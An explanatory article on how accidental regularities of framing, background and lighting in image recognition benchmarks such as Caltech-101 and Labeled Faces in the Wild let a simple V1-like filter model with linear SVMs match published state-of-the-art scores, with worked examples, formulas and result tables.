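# How low-level regularities in image recognition benchmarks let simple systems match state-of-the-art scores

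## What a recognition benchmark measures, and what a low-level regularity is

Object recognition is the task of naming what a picture shows, such as a car, a flamingo or a particular person's face. Computer vision researchers compare systems for this task on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of photographs, each labelled with the right answer, and a rule for computing a score. A high score ought to mean that the system can recognise the things named on the labels. *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo, 2008) cast doubt on this by showing that a very simple system, with no means of coping with changes of view, matched or beat the best published systems on one of the most popular benchmarks of the time. A year later the same group reported a similar result for faces. The simple systems probably scored well by using accidental regularities of brightness,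 layout or background that correlate with the labels.

### From photographs to a score

To run a benchmark, a researcher splits the photographs into a training set and a test set. The system turns each photograph into features, a list of numbers that can be the pixel values themselves or something computed from them. A classifier then learns from the features and labels of the training photographs how to label new photographs from their features. A standard classifier of the 2000s was the support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Finally, the classifier labels the test photographs, and its accuracy is the fraction it gets right.

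Accuracy means little without a baseline. The usual baseline is chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two equally frequent classes and 10% with ten.

The two benchmarks most relevant here are Caltech-101 and Labeled Faces in the Wild. Caltech-101, collected in September 2003, contains 9,144 photographs in 101 object categories and one "background" category. Most categories hold about 50 photographs, and the largest holds about 800 (Li, Andreetto and Ranzato, 2022, *Caltech 101*). *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, which Huang, Ramesh and colleagues released in 2007, contains 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people. A system must decide whether two photographs show the same person, and no one in the training pairs appears in the corresponding test pairs.

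Caltech-101 and Labeled Faces in the Wild have slightly different scoring rules. On Caltech-101, Pinto and colleagues followed the common practice of training on 15 or 30 photographs per category and testing on up to 30 others. They averaged the accuracy scores of the individual categories, because some of the largest categories (airplanes, faces, motorbikes, cars) are also among the easiest and would otherwise inflate the overall score. They repeated the procedure on ten random splits. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, researchers train on nine subsets of the data, test on the tenth, rotate through all ten and report the mean. Chance level is 50% on Labeled Faces in the Wild but below 1% on Caltech-101, so the scores above 60% that the best systems had reached on Caltech-101 by 2007 looked like real progress towards recognition.

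### Why recognition is hard

Object recognition is difficult because a single object can cast infinitely many images on the retina, as its position, size, pose, lighting and surrounding clutter vary (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007). Turning a mug by thirty degrees, or carrying it from a desk to a window, changes nearly every pixel, but the correct label is still "mug". Changes that alter the image but not what it shows are called identity-preserving variation. Invariance is the ability to give the same answer despite them.

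A benchmark therefore tests invariance only as far as its photographs vary. A system can pass even a test with a hundred categories without any invariance if each category shows its object in one stock view. Pinto and colleagues complained that nobody had controlled how view, position and size varied in Caltech-101, so nobody could tell from a good score which kinds of variation, if any, a system could handle.

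### Low-level regularities

Write *X* for a photograph, *Y* for its label, and *g(X)* for some simple property computed from the pixels, such as mean brightness or the amount of green in the lower half. Suppose that *g* is not the thing to be recognised. The dataset has a low-level regularity if, within it, the label depends statistically on *g*:

P(*Y* = *y* | *g(X)* = *v*) ≠ P(*Y* = *y*) for some label *y* and some value *v*.

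In words, measuring the property changes how likely the possible labels are. Statistical dependence is broader than correlation in the everyday sense of two quantities rising together. For example, people's names have no numerical order, but an image's brightness can still help predict the name of the person in it.

Whether a property counts as "the thing to be recognised" depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) starts with the features that are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and treats any correlation between the label and another feature as spurious, however strong it is. Its running example is a set of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. The water in the background is irrelevant when the task is to classify the bird, but if the task were to classify the habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird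 would be the spurious feature.

The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that exist only in the sample. Waterbirds really do spend more time on water, so a rule that relies on water will still do somewhat better than guessing on new photographs of birds. But if one photographer signed all the waterbird pictures and nobody signed the landbird pictures, a rule that relies on the signature becomes worthless once the pictures come from somebody else.

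### Why a random split does not reveal them

Suppose a researcher wants to test face recognition on ten people. She photographs each person 20 times in a separate session, and the light drifts a little between sessions. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the first person's photographs average 102, the second person's 106, and so on in steps of 4 up to 138. Within a session, brightness varies from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of 1.

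She now assigns 15 photographs of each person at random to training and 5 to testing. The "recogniser" computes one number per photograph, its mean brightness, and picks the person whose training average is closest. It errs only when a photograph strays more than 2 units, half a step, towards a neighbour. Eight of the ten people have a neighbour on both sides and two have a neighbour on one side only, so

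accuracy ≈ 1 − 1.8 × *Q*(*d* / 2*s*),

where *d* is the step between sessions, *s* is the spread within a session, and *Q*(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution lying more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. With *d* = 4 and *s* = 1, accuracy is about 96%, or 48 of the 50 test photographs, against a chance level of 10%. The regularity does not have to be this clean. If the spread doubles to 2, accuracy is still 71%. If the spread equals the whole step between sessions, it is 44%, more than four times chance.

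This recogniser would do equally well if someone painted over the faces. The random split does not reveal this, because both parts of the data come from the same ten sessions. Drawing ten random splits and reporting the standard deviation does not help either, because the standard deviation measures how much the score depends on which photographs landed in which part, and all ten splits share the same drift in the light. A second day of photography would reveal the problem. If the ten people were matched to the ten light levels in a new random order, the brightness rule would get one person in ten right on average.

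If anything, more data of the same kind makes the problem worse. Grosse's lecture notes *Object Recognition with Conv Nets* contrast the problem with ordinary overfitting, in which a classifier picks up accidents of the training photographs that do not recur in the test photographs. Ordinary overfitting produces a poor test score, and a large enough training set cures it. A bias in how somebody collected the data is present in both the training and test photographs, so exploiting it looks like successful generalisation. In the toy example, extra photographs from the same sessions would only give the recogniser a better estimate of each session's brightness.

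Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated the same thing with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the location. All three also pass a test set drawn in the same way, so such a test cannot show which rule the network learned. The network did very well on such a test but fell to random guessing on pictures in which location no longer predicted the label, because it had learned to use location.

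Real benchmarks behave similarly. The organisers of the 2005 PASCAL challenge, a competition in recognising motorbikes, bicycles, cars and people, supplied two test sets. They made the first by randomly splitting images from standard collections, and gathered the second afresh from image search and local photographs. Every method did worse on the second set. The drop alone proves little, because the organisers had also chosen the new photographs to vary more in size, pose and clutter. But Ponce, Berg and colleagues, in *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (2006), report a follow-up experiment in which a classifier received only features from outside the object. It could often name the category on the first test set, but did less well on the second, where it was close to chance for bicycles. So the first set was easy partly because the random split had carried a link between object and background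 from the training images into the test.

The same problem occurs in chemistry. Researchers who predict molecular properties found that random splits inflate their models' scores, because the datasets contain many near-copies of the same structure. According to *Splytters* (2026), they now often keep molecules with the same core structure on one side of the split, or train on older compounds and test on newer ones.

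### How regularities get into photographs

Many low-level regularities come from how people take photographs. Most of the photographs in Caltech-101 were deliberately framed, and people tend to put the object in the middle and show it from its most familiar side. Torralba and Efros (2011) call this capture bias in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. In their example, an image search for "mug" returns mugs whose handles nearly all point to the right.

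Selection narrows the range of pictures further. Caltech-101's creators picked nouns from a dictionary, downloaded candidates from Google Image Search and removed by hand whatever did not fit the category. A keyword search returns particular kinds of picture, and a person cleaning the results will probably keep the clear ones. According to Grosse, the creators also flipped some pictures so that objects of the same kind faced the same way, and rotated certain categories because their own method had trouble with upright objects. The rotation left distinctive marks in the images, so a classifier could in principle identify the minaret pictures from those marks alone. The successor set, Caltech-256, avoids these marks, which Caltech's description of the set lists as one of the improvements.

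Labeled Faces in the Wild was filtered by an automatic face detector, and includes only faces that the detector found. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the set therefore has few side views, few views from above or below, and faces that are usually centred and similar in size. They also report few photographs in extreme lighting, which they attribute to the news sources. Centring reduces the identity-preserving variation that a system has to overcome, so even a crude position-by-position comparison of two photographs tends to line up eyes with eyes and mouth with mouth. Unlike the light in the toy example, centring does not tie any name to any pixel value.

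Photographing each person in a single session is an older problem, common in face sets made in laboratories. Light, focus and camera position can then identify the person. In *Evaluation of Face Datasets*, Shamir (2008) identified people in several such sets from blank patches of background, and suggested taking each photograph on a different day. News photographs should be safer, since the same athlete may appear at a match and at a press conference. Using different people for training and testing also prevents a system from relying on memorised lighting for each person. However, the system can still learn to treat similar surroundings as a sign of the same person, and this rule carries over to people who were not in the training set. Huang and colleagues removed duplicates but noted that some pairs remain in which different photographers caught the same celebrity at almost the same moment.

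Backgrounds are another regularity. Cows often appear on grass, and boats on water. Torralba and Efros ask how to ensure that a classifier relies on the boat rather than the water when every boat in the dataset is on water. Their answer is to include many images of rivers, lakes and seas without boats, which few datasets do. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) mentions a less obvious link in ImageNet, a much larger successor to these datasets, where freight cars often appear with graffiti.

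### The average images of Caltech-101

Ponce and colleagues published a composite, made by Antonio Torralba from 100 of the Caltech-101 categories, that shows some of this directly. Torralba resized every photograph to 150 × 128 pixels, averaged the colour values at each pixel across each category, and stretched the result to the full range of brightness. A person can still recognise many of the categories from these averages, which would have been roughly even fields of colour if the objects had varied widely in position and pose. Ponce and colleagues concluded that most photographs have little or no clutter, that the objects tend to be centred, and that most objects appear in a stereotyped pose.

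In the definition above, let *g(X)* be the brightness of one pixel. A category's average image shows, at that pixel, the expected value of *g(X)* given the label. When those values differ between categories, the pixel carries information about the label. Much of this information comes from the object itself, but it is a low-level regularity because the framing is fixed. If each object were shifted by a random amount, most of the dependence between any one pixel and the label would disappear, although the object would still be in the picture.

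Stretching the brightness of an average image makes faint patterns visible, so a legible average does not show how strong the regularity is. Averaging also keeps only what recurs at the same place in the frame, so an even average does not rule out regularities. A background texture that goes with the label would blur away if its details fell differently in each photograph, but a classifier could still use it. This limit applies to the ten categories of the 2006 PASCAL challenge, where Ponce and colleagues take close to uniform averages as some evidence of greater variety.

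### Shortcuts and null models

A regularity is a property of a dataset, and a given system may or may not use it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a regularity, works on the benchmark and fails where the regularity is absent. This is close to the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, but Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no agreed formal definition in the field. Some researchers define a shortcut by its failure on data of a different kind, others by the lack of a causal link between feature and label, and others by its fragility under tiny deliberate changes to the image. Failure on different data is the criterion that matters for judging a benchmark score.

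A regularity in a benchmark does not prove that a system depends on it. In the PASCAL experiment, background features alone were often enough to identify the category, but adding them to object features did not improve the results.

A null model is a deliberately simple system that lacks the ability a task is meant to require. Researchers run it to see how high a score can get without that ability. If a system with no invariance reaches a certain accuracy, then accuracy up to that level is not evidence of invariance in any other system. A null model does not identify the regularity responsible for its score, but it provides a much better baseline than random guessing. On Caltech-101, where chance is below 1%, Pinto and colleagues gave a linear SVM only the grey values of the pixels. It reached 16.1% accuracy with 15 training photographs per category and 17.3% with 30.

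Researchers had an early warning of this. The first method published on Caltech-101, in 2004, scored 17%, and a baseline that matched shrunken grey photographs against one another scored 16%. Ponce and colleagues put that comparison in a footnote as a reminder that baselines are always necessary. By 2006 the leading methods scored about 60%, far above anything raw pixels could reach. Researchers could reasonably suppose that the gap reflected some progress on invariance, but testing this required a stronger null model than raw pixels.

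## The V1-like model and its score on Caltech-101

Pinto and colleagues took their stronger null model from neuroscience. V1 is the first area of the primate cortex to process visual information, and many of its cells respond to lines of a particular direction at a particular place in the field of view. *Simple and Complex cell simulations*, part of the documentation for the Vintch model of V1 cells, describes two classic types. Simple cells are highly sensitive to a line's exact position, while complex cells respond about equally if the line shifts a little, probably because they pool the outputs of several simple cells. The V1-like model roughly imitates simple cells but has no counterpart to complex cells or to any later stage of the visual system, so a neuroscientist would expect it to be poor at recognising objects.

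### From a photograph to 86,400 numbers

The model converts a photograph to greyscale and resizes it so that the longer edge is 150 pixels. It then subtracts the mean grey value and divides by the standard deviation, which gives every picture the same average brightness and overall contrast. The brightness rule from the example of the ten people would therefore not work on these pictures.

The model then normalises the image locally. It subtracts from each pixel the mean of the 3 × 3 window around it, then divides the result by the Euclidean norm of the nine mean-subtracted values in that window, but only if the norm is greater than 1. The division therefore reduces strong contrasts without amplifying faint ones.

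Suppose brightness jumps by *s* at a sharp vertical edge, and a window has two columns on the dark side and one on the bright side. After the mean is subtracted, six pixels have the value −*s*/3 and three have the value 2*s*/3, which gives a norm of √2 × *s*. Every such edge with a jump above about 0.7 standard deviations therefore has the same strength after normalization, so a black car and a dark grey car on the same pale road would have almost identical outlines.

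The model then applies 96 Gabor filters, each 43 × 43 pixels. A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades towards its rim:

*G*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x*² + *y*²) / 2*σ*²) × cos(2π*f*(*x* cos *θ* + *y* sin *θ*)).

Here *x* and *y* are distances from the filter's centre, *σ* sets how quickly the stripes fade (9 pixels in this model), *f* is the number of stripe cycles per pixel, and *θ* is the direction in which the stripes alternate. The 96 filters combine 16 directions with six frequencies: 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/6, 1/11 and 1/18 cycles per pixel. Rotating such a filter by 180 degrees leaves it unchanged, so 16 distinct, evenly spaced directions are 11.25 degrees apart. The model also shifts each filter to a mean of zero, so that a uniform area produces no response, and scales it to a norm of 1.

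The model applies a filter at a point by laying it over the image, multiplying each pixel by the filter value on top of it and adding up the products. The sum is large when light parts of the image lie under the light stripes and dark parts under the dark ones. A filter at 1/18 cycles per pixel has stripes 9 pixels wide and responds to broad bars, while one at 1/2 cycles per pixel has stripes one pixel wide and responds to the finest texture. Each filter therefore measures how much the image around a point looks like stripes of one width running in one direction. The model repeats this at every pixel for every filter. Pinto and colleagues chose the number of filters to approximate the brain, where V1 has roughly 100 times as many neurons as nerve fibres arriving from the retina.

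Two more steps imitate how neurons limit their output. The model sets every negative response to 0 and every response above 1 to 1. It then normalises again, using the 864 values in a 3 × 3 window across all 96 filters. It subtracts their mean and divides by their norm, unless the norm is below 1. As a result, a line counts for less in a patch full of lines in all directions than it does on its own.

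A square photograph produces 150 × 150 × 96 = 2,160,000 values at this point, too many to handle comfortably. The model therefore averages each filter's output over 17 × 17 pixels and samples it on a 30 × 30 grid. This leaves 30 × 30 × 96 = 86,400 features, whatever the shape of the original photograph. Each feature measures how much of one kind of stripe appears near one point in the image.

### The classifier

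All the steps so far are fixed in advance, and learning begins only with the classifier. Pinto and colleagues first rescaled each feature to have mean zero and standard deviation one across the training photographs. They then used principal components analysis to replace the 86,400 features with a smaller set of axes, the directions in which the training photographs differ most. They kept one axis per training photograph, which gave 1,530 axes with 15 photographs in each of the 102 categories and 3,060 with 30. This loses nothing that distinguishes one training photograph from another, because 1,530 points cannot spread out in more than 1,530 directions.

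Finally, a linear SVM learns to separate each category from all the others. For category *k* it computes

score(*k*) = **w**ₖ · **x** + *b*ₖ,

where **x** is the list of features, **w**ₖ a list of learned weights and *b*ₖ a constant. The photograph gets the label with the highest score. Because the score is a plain weighted sum, each category amounts to a template that says how much each kind of stripe counts at each place in the frame.

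### What the model lacks

The model has no mechanism that connects the features an object activates in one position, size or pose with those it activates in another. If an object moves 30 pixels to the right, a fifth of the width of the frame, its outline activates features six grid points away, where the template has different weights. If the object doubles in size, its outline moves and its markings also activate filters with wider stripes. If it turns to face the camera, many of the lines change altogether. The model can handle such changes only if the training photographs already include them. It also does not use colour, represent an object's parts or separate an object from its background.

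Pinto and colleagues say that the model has no "explicit" mechanism for tolerating variation, but it does have some implicit tolerance. They averaged over 17 × 17 pixels to reduce the number of features, and this also means that a shift of two or three pixels changes little. The averaging is a small-scale version of the pooling that probably makes complex cells tolerant. Seventeen pixels are about 11% of the image's longer edge, so the averaging helps when an object is slightly off-centre but not when it could be anywhere in the picture.

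### The optional extra features

Pinto and colleagues also ran a second version with about 30,000 additional features. Some were the grey values of the picture, shrunk to 100 × 100 pixels. The others were histograms, which count how often each value occurs at various stages of the model. One set covered the four quarters of the picture separately, and the others covered the whole picture. They wanted to see how much further obvious, easy tricks could raise the score without making the model conceptually more complicated.

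The second version is a slightly less pure null model than the first. Its histogram of the whole picture does not record where anything is, so it changes little when an object moves across a plain background. Its grey values also restore gradual changes from light to dark, which local normalisation largely removes.

The text of the 2008 paper gives a single pair of scores for "both cases", and only a bar chart shows the two versions separately. The scores in the text therefore do not show how much the extra features added.

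### The scores

Pinto and colleagues compared the model with five systems published in 2006, some of them also inspired by biology. One of these, from *SVM-KNN* (Zhang, Berg and colleagues, 2006), combines nearest-neighbour matching with SVMs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Caltech-101, averaged over categories.

| System | 15 training photographs per category | 30 training photographs per category |
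|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.98% | 0.98% |
| Raw pixels with a linear SVM | 16.1% | 17.3% |
| SVM-KNN | 59.05% | 66.23% |
| V1-like model | 61% | 67% |

The V1-like model scored about two percentage points higher than SVM-KNN with 15 training photographs and less than one point higher with 30. Either system's score varies by around half a point to a point between runs, so the second result is closer to a tie than to a win. Even a tie undermines the view that a score in the sixties showed progress on invariance, because the V1-like model had almost no invariance. It scored 45 to 50 points higher than the raw-pixel baseline, which used the same type of classifier, so the gain came from fixed filters and some normalisation.

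Pinto and colleagues acknowledged one exception, a 2007 method by Varma and Ray that combined several existing approaches and scored higher. Later systems have surpassed all of these scores. *Table of results for Caltech 101 dataset* (Jarckry, 2018) lists 86.5% for a 2013 deep network pretrained on ImageNet and 91.4% for a deep network from 2014, both with 30 training photographs per category.

A weakness of the 2008 comparison is that the rival scores came from other people's papers, which used different random splits and software. Pinto, Barhomi and colleagues later removed most of this weakness in *Comparing State-of-the-Art Visual Features on Invariant Object Recognition Tasks*. They obtained or rebuilt five leading feature sets, checked that each matched or slightly exceeded its published score, and ran all of them on the same splits, with 15 training and 15 test photographs per category.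 The V1-like features, apparently in the version with the extras, still scored highest, even without principal components analysis, so that step was evidently not essential.

It is less clear why the model did better than biologically inspired rivals that have their own V1-like stage. Pinto and colleagues thought the gap probably came from differences within that stage, such as more features, larger filters, clipping and local normalisation, but they did not test these one by one. Some of the score may therefore reflect good engineering of a simple idea. The benchmark would still be a poor test of invariance, because none of these differences makes the model much more tolerant of a change of view.

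### The larger set, Caltech-256

On Caltech-256, which has 257 categories including one for clutter, the V1-like model scored 24% with 15 training photographs per category, compared with 0.39% for chance. This was competitive with the early published results on the set. Chart labels in Pinto's doctoral thesis, *Forward Engineering Object Recognition* (2011), show that the model tested was the version with the extra features.

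The fall from 61% to 24% has more than one possible cause. Caltech-256 has more than twice as many categories, and its makers also tried to make the photographs harder. *Caltech256 Image Dataset* (Griffin, Holub and Perona, 2006) lists "left-right aligned" objects among the drawbacks of Caltech-101, and its makers stopped aligning them in the new set. Griffin (2013) also reports more variation in pose and background in Caltech-256. When he drew 100 categories from each set, accuracy on Caltech-256 was about 60% lower, so the number of categories is not the whole explanation. However, he did not make this comparison with the V1-like model.

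The V1-like model stayed roughly level with its early rivals on the new set, Caltech-256. If it had been the only system to benefit from the alignment, it should have lost ground to them. Either those rivals had depended on alignment to a similar degree, or Caltech-256 still contained enough other regularities to keep a simple system competitive.

### The controls

Pinto and colleagues ran several checks for mistakes that could explain the simple system's surprising score. The scores barely varied across the ten random splits, which rules out a lucky draw of photographs. They also ran the classification with two different SVM programs and got identical results, so a quirk in one program was not responsible.

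Because the score is an average over categories, the few large, easy ones cannot account for it. Grauman and Darrell, in *Updated Pyramid Match Kernel results on the Caltech101 data set*, averaged the same way for their own system, one of the five rivals. A minor drawback of this method is that a category with one test photograph counts as much as a category with 30. The smallest category, inline skates, has 31 photographs, so training on 30 leaves only one for testing, and the category scores either 0% or 100% in any one split.

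An earlier version of Caltech-101 contained duplicate images, which a classifier could memorise. Pinto and colleagues therefore confirmed by hand that no image was in both the training and test sets. They computed the rescaling and the principal components from the training photographs alone, so these steps could not leak information about the test photographs into the classifier.

Two further controls tested the whole procedure. The first replaced the photographs with noise images, which contain nothing to recognise, so a score above chance would have meant that the labels were leaking in some other way, such as through the order of the files. The second kept the photographs but scrambled the labels. This removed any systematic connection between the two, so a score above chance would have pointed to a fault in the training or scoring. Accuracy fell to chance in both controls.

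These controls make it very likely that the model extracted information about the categories from the photographs, but they cannot show what kind of information it was. Scrambling the labels breaks the link between "flamingo" and both the shape of a flamingo and the background flamingos tend to have. Noise images also remove both the object and the background, so a system that relied entirely on shortcuts would pass all of these checks.

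### Which regularities the filters could use

Two years before the V1-like result, Ponce and colleagues warned that descriptors that cover nearly the whole image and don't tolerate changes in size or rotation might do well on photographs as uniform as those in Caltech-101. The V1-like model closely fits this description, and its design shows how such a system could succeed.

The height of an object's contour in the frame, such as the line along the top of an aircraft's fuselage, varies between photographs. A feature centred on the average height picks up the contour when it lies less than 8.5 pixels (half the width of the averaging window) from that height. If the contour's height has a standard deviation of 5 pixels, this happens in 91% of the photographs, compared with 33% for a standard deviation of 20 pixels and 17% for 40. In carefully framed photographs, a single feature can therefore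 be a fairly dependable sign of the category, and the classifier adds up thousands of them.

This may also explain the model's large lead over raw pixels. White cars and black cars tend to cancel out in a weighted sum of brightness values, although their outlines run through the same parts of the frame. A Gabor filter responds to a light line when centred on it, and to a dark line when centred half a stripe cycle to one side. After clipping and averaging, both kinds of line raise the same feature, except at the widest stripe width. So the model can tolerate differences in paint and lighting between two cars if they are in the same place and face the same way.

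Pinto and colleagues noted that backgrounds in Caltech-101 vary strongly with the category. The filters cover the whole frame, so they respond to foliage, brickwork or a blank studio wall as readily as to the object. The fine-striped filters would separate a plain background from a textured one even if the texture were arranged differently in every photograph. Oriented filters could also easily detect the straight, slanted borders left by rotating some pictures.

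All of this is an inference from three facts. The model succeeds, it lacks the means to cope with changes of view, and the photographs contain regularities it could use. Pinto and colleagues did not cover the objects in Caltech-101, swap the backgrounds or shift the test photographs to see how far the score fell. They also did not report which features had the largest weights. It is unknown how many of the 61 points come from outlines in a fixed pose, from backgrounds or from artefacts.

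Indirect evidence suggests that consistent object placement contributes to the V1-like model's score. Griffin tested a simple correlation classifier on Caltech-256, and it classified self-propelled lawn mowers, motorbikes, trilobites, guitar picks and Saturn most accurately. He observed that in all these categories the object tends to be in the same place from one image to the next. His classifier differs from the V1-like model, but both compare images position by position.

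By contrast, the texture of a small area seems to help little on its own. Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, gave a classifier only a 20 × 20 pixel patch from the centre of each Caltech-101 photograph. It scored 4.5%, against a chance level of 1%. That is far below 61%, but the test did not measure how well a classifier could do by combining textures from the whole photograph.

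### An overlooked good model, or an inadequate test

Pinto and colleagues considered two explanations for the score. Either the V1-like model was a good model of object recognition that everyone had overlooked, or Caltech-101 did not properly test object recognition. They doubted the first from the start, since neuroscientists would generally regard such a model as a straw man. They then tested the model on computer-rendered images of cars and planes in increasingly varied views. Its accuracy fell to chance, and they concluded that Caltech-101 was an inadequate test.

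These two options don't cover every possibility. A system can cope badly with changes of view and still be fairly good at a narrower task, such as telling chairs from lamps in standard views even though individual chairs differ. Caltech-101 tests this ability to some extent, and LeCun, Lowe and colleagues replied in *Object Recognition, Computer Vision, and the Caltech 101* that its makers had left out the other kinds of variation on purpose. Pinto later wrote that the result did not necessarily make Caltech-101 useless, or mean that systems with high scores contained no good ideas. He proposed judging their scores against a baseline that takes the low-level regularities into account. For a system trained on 30 photographs per category, this raises the baseline from 1% to 67%.

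## Simple features on Labeled Faces in the Wild

Pinto, DiCarlo and Cox next tested the V1-like model on faces, without changing it from the version they had used for Caltech-101. They presented their first results, *Establishing Good Benchmarks and Baselines for Face Recognition*, in October 2008 at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV). In the workshop programme, ECCV's *Detection, Alignment, and Recognition* (2008), their talk is in the same session as one by Lior Wolf, Tal Hassner and Yaniv Taigman, whose system became the model's closest rival.

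### Four older face sets

Many older face benchmarks use laboratory photographs. A system learns from a few photographs of each person and then must name the person in the others. Pinto's thesis, which includes a lightly edited version of the workshop paper, reports the V1-like model's scores on four such sets. ORL contains small grey pictures of 40 people, with some variation in pose, lighting and expression. Yale and AR vary the lighting and expression in fixed steps, and AR adds sunglasses and scarves. CVL shows each person from five directions.

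| Face set | People | Chance level | Training photographs per person | V1-like model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORL | 40 | 2.5% | 8 | 100% |
| Yale | 15 | 6.67% | 8 | over 99% |
| AR | 120 | 0.83% | 8 | over 98% |
| CVL, frontal views only | 114 | 0.88% | 2 | over 90% |
| CVL, all views | 114 | 0.88% | 3 | about 50% |

On ORL, even raw pixels scored above 98%, which leaves almost no room for a better system to score higher. On AR, the V1-like model did about as well as the published systems or better, and on CVL, it beat them under both procedures.

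The two CVL results are the most informative, because both tests used photographs of the same people. Accuracy fell from over 90% to about 50% when the photographs included side views, even though the model had one more training photograph per person, as one would expect from a system that cannot connect a profile with a frontal view. But 50% was still higher than the published result for the same procedure, so there is little reason to think the published system had solved this problem either.

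### Same person or different people

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) tests whether a system can tell if two photographs show the same person. Most people in the set (4,069 of 5,749) appear in only one photograph, so they can appear only in mismatched pairs. The official test has 6,000 pairs in ten subsets, each with 300 matched and 300 mismatched pairs. In each of ten rounds, a system trains on nine subsets and classifies the 600 pairs in the remaining one.

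Because the training and test pairs show different people, the V1-like model cannot learn a template for each person, as it did for each category of Caltech-101. It has to learn which differences between two photographs matter. For this purpose, Pinto and his co-authors turned each pair into a single list of differences. If *x*ᵢ and *z*ᵢ are the values of feature *i* in the two photographs, the corresponding entry is

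*d*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)².

Comparing two pictures gives 86,400 differences, one for each of the model's features. Each one measures how much the pictures differ in one kind of stripe at one place in the frame. A linear SVM then learns a weight for each difference and the threshold between "same" and "different".

Raw grey values scored 59.95%, the V1-like model 64.21%, and the version with the extra features 68.08%. *Labeled Faces in the Wild: A Survey* (2016) reports 60.02% for eigenfaces, a method from 1991 that compares faces along the main directions in which their pixels vary. This is almost the same score as for raw grey values. The best early results on LFW were around 72% to 73%, so this time the null model fell short of the state of the art.

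Pinto and his co-authors considered LFW better than the older sets because it still had headroom, the gap between a null model's score and a perfect score. But they wanted researchers to compare new results with a baseline of 68% rather than the chance level of 50%.

A system could score that high without recognising anyone. Suppose that a quarter of the people in the pairs are women, and that a system can detect a person's sex but nothing else. It answers "different" when the sexes differ and "same" otherwise, so it gets every matched pair right. Two people drawn at random differ in sex with probability 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 37.5%, so it also gets 37.5% of the mismatched pairs right. With equal numbers of matched and mismatched pairs, its overall accuracy is 68.75%. The V1-like model probably does not work like this, but the example shows that random mismatched pairs make the task much easier than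 telling apart people who look alike.

### Multiple kernel learning

Other groups soon raised scores on LFW and similar sets by combining many kinds of features. In *How far can you get with a modern face recognition test set*, Pinto, DiCarlo and Cox (2009) tested whether combining only simple features would also raise scores. If it did, a higher score would not necessarily mean progress on invariance.

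The raw pixels came in six variants, in grey or colour and with no blur, slight blur or stronger blur. The V1-like model came in four variants, each with and without the extra features, for a total of eight. Variant A was the original model, B used photographs shrunk to half the size, C used larger filters, and D used 864 filters of 125 × 125 pixels instead of the original 96.

For each variant, they then compared the two photographs of a pair in six ways. They computed the squared difference, the absolute difference and the square root of the absolute difference, each for the full picture of 250 × 250 pixels and for the central 150 × 150 pixels. The three formulas differ in how much weight they give to large differences. If one feature differs by 0.1 and another by 0.4, the second counts 16 times as much with the squared difference, four times as much with the absolute difference, and twice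 as much with the square root.

Each of the six comparisons gives a kernel, a table of similarities between the training examples, which here are pairs of photographs. The entry *K*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is large when pair *i* and pair *j* have similar lists of differences under comparison *k*. The six pixel variants yield 36 kernels, and the eight V1-like variants yield 48.

An ordinary SVM uses one kernel. Multiple kernel learning (MKL) uses a weighted average of several, and learns the weights together with the classifier. The score of a pair *i* is

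*f*(*i*) = Σₖ *β*ₖ Σⱼ *α*ⱼ *K*ₖ(*i*, *j*) + *b*,

and a positive score means "same person". Training chooses the values of *β*, *α* and *b* that minimise

½ Σₖ *β*ₖ *α*ᵀ*K*ₖ*α* + *C* Σᵢ *ξ*ᵢ,

where *ξ*ᵢ = max(0, 1 − *y*ᵢ*f*(*i*)), every *β*ₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ *β*ₖ = 1.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *β*ₖ is the share of kernel *k* in the average.
- *α*ⱼ is the influence of training pair *j* on the score, and *α* is the list of all these influences.
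- *b* is a constant that moves the threshold.
- *y*ᵢ is the correct answer for training pair *i*, +1 for "same" and −1 for "different".
- *ξ*ᵢ is the penalty for pair *i*. It is zero if the score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1, and grows as the score moves the wrong way.
- *C* sets how much these penalties count against the first term, which is small when the margin between the two classes is wide.

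Pinto and his co-authors set *C* to 10,000 in all their experiments. They also scaled each kernel so that its diagonal entries added up to 1, because otherwise a kernel could gain influence just by containing larger numbers.

The kernels here were all linear, which severely limits how sophisticated a system MKL can build from simple parts. The formula for *f*(*i*) reduces to a weighted sum of all the differences in all the lists. Apart from a few histograms among the extra features, every difference compares the same place in both photographs. If an eye is in different places in the two photographs, no choice of weights will make the system match them up.

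### A record score from simple features

The table gives accuracy on the official test. The figure after ± is the standard error over the ten subsets.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pixels, grey, no blur (6 kernels) | 66.02% ± 0.53 |
| Pixels, colour, no blur (6 kernels) | 68.33% ± 0.50 |
| Pixels, all variants (36 kernels) | 68.22% ± 0.41 |
| V1-like A (6 kernels) | 76.55% ± 0.49 |
| V1-like A with extra features (6 kernels) | 78.52% ± 0.49 |
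| V1-like, all variants (48 kernels) | 79.35% ± 0.55 |
| Nowak and Jurie, 2007 | 73.93% ± 0.49 |
| Wolf, Hassner and Taigman, 2008 | 78.47% ± 0.51 |

The 48 V1-like kernels together scored 0.88 points higher on LFW than the best published method, but this lead is less than twice the standard error of either score.

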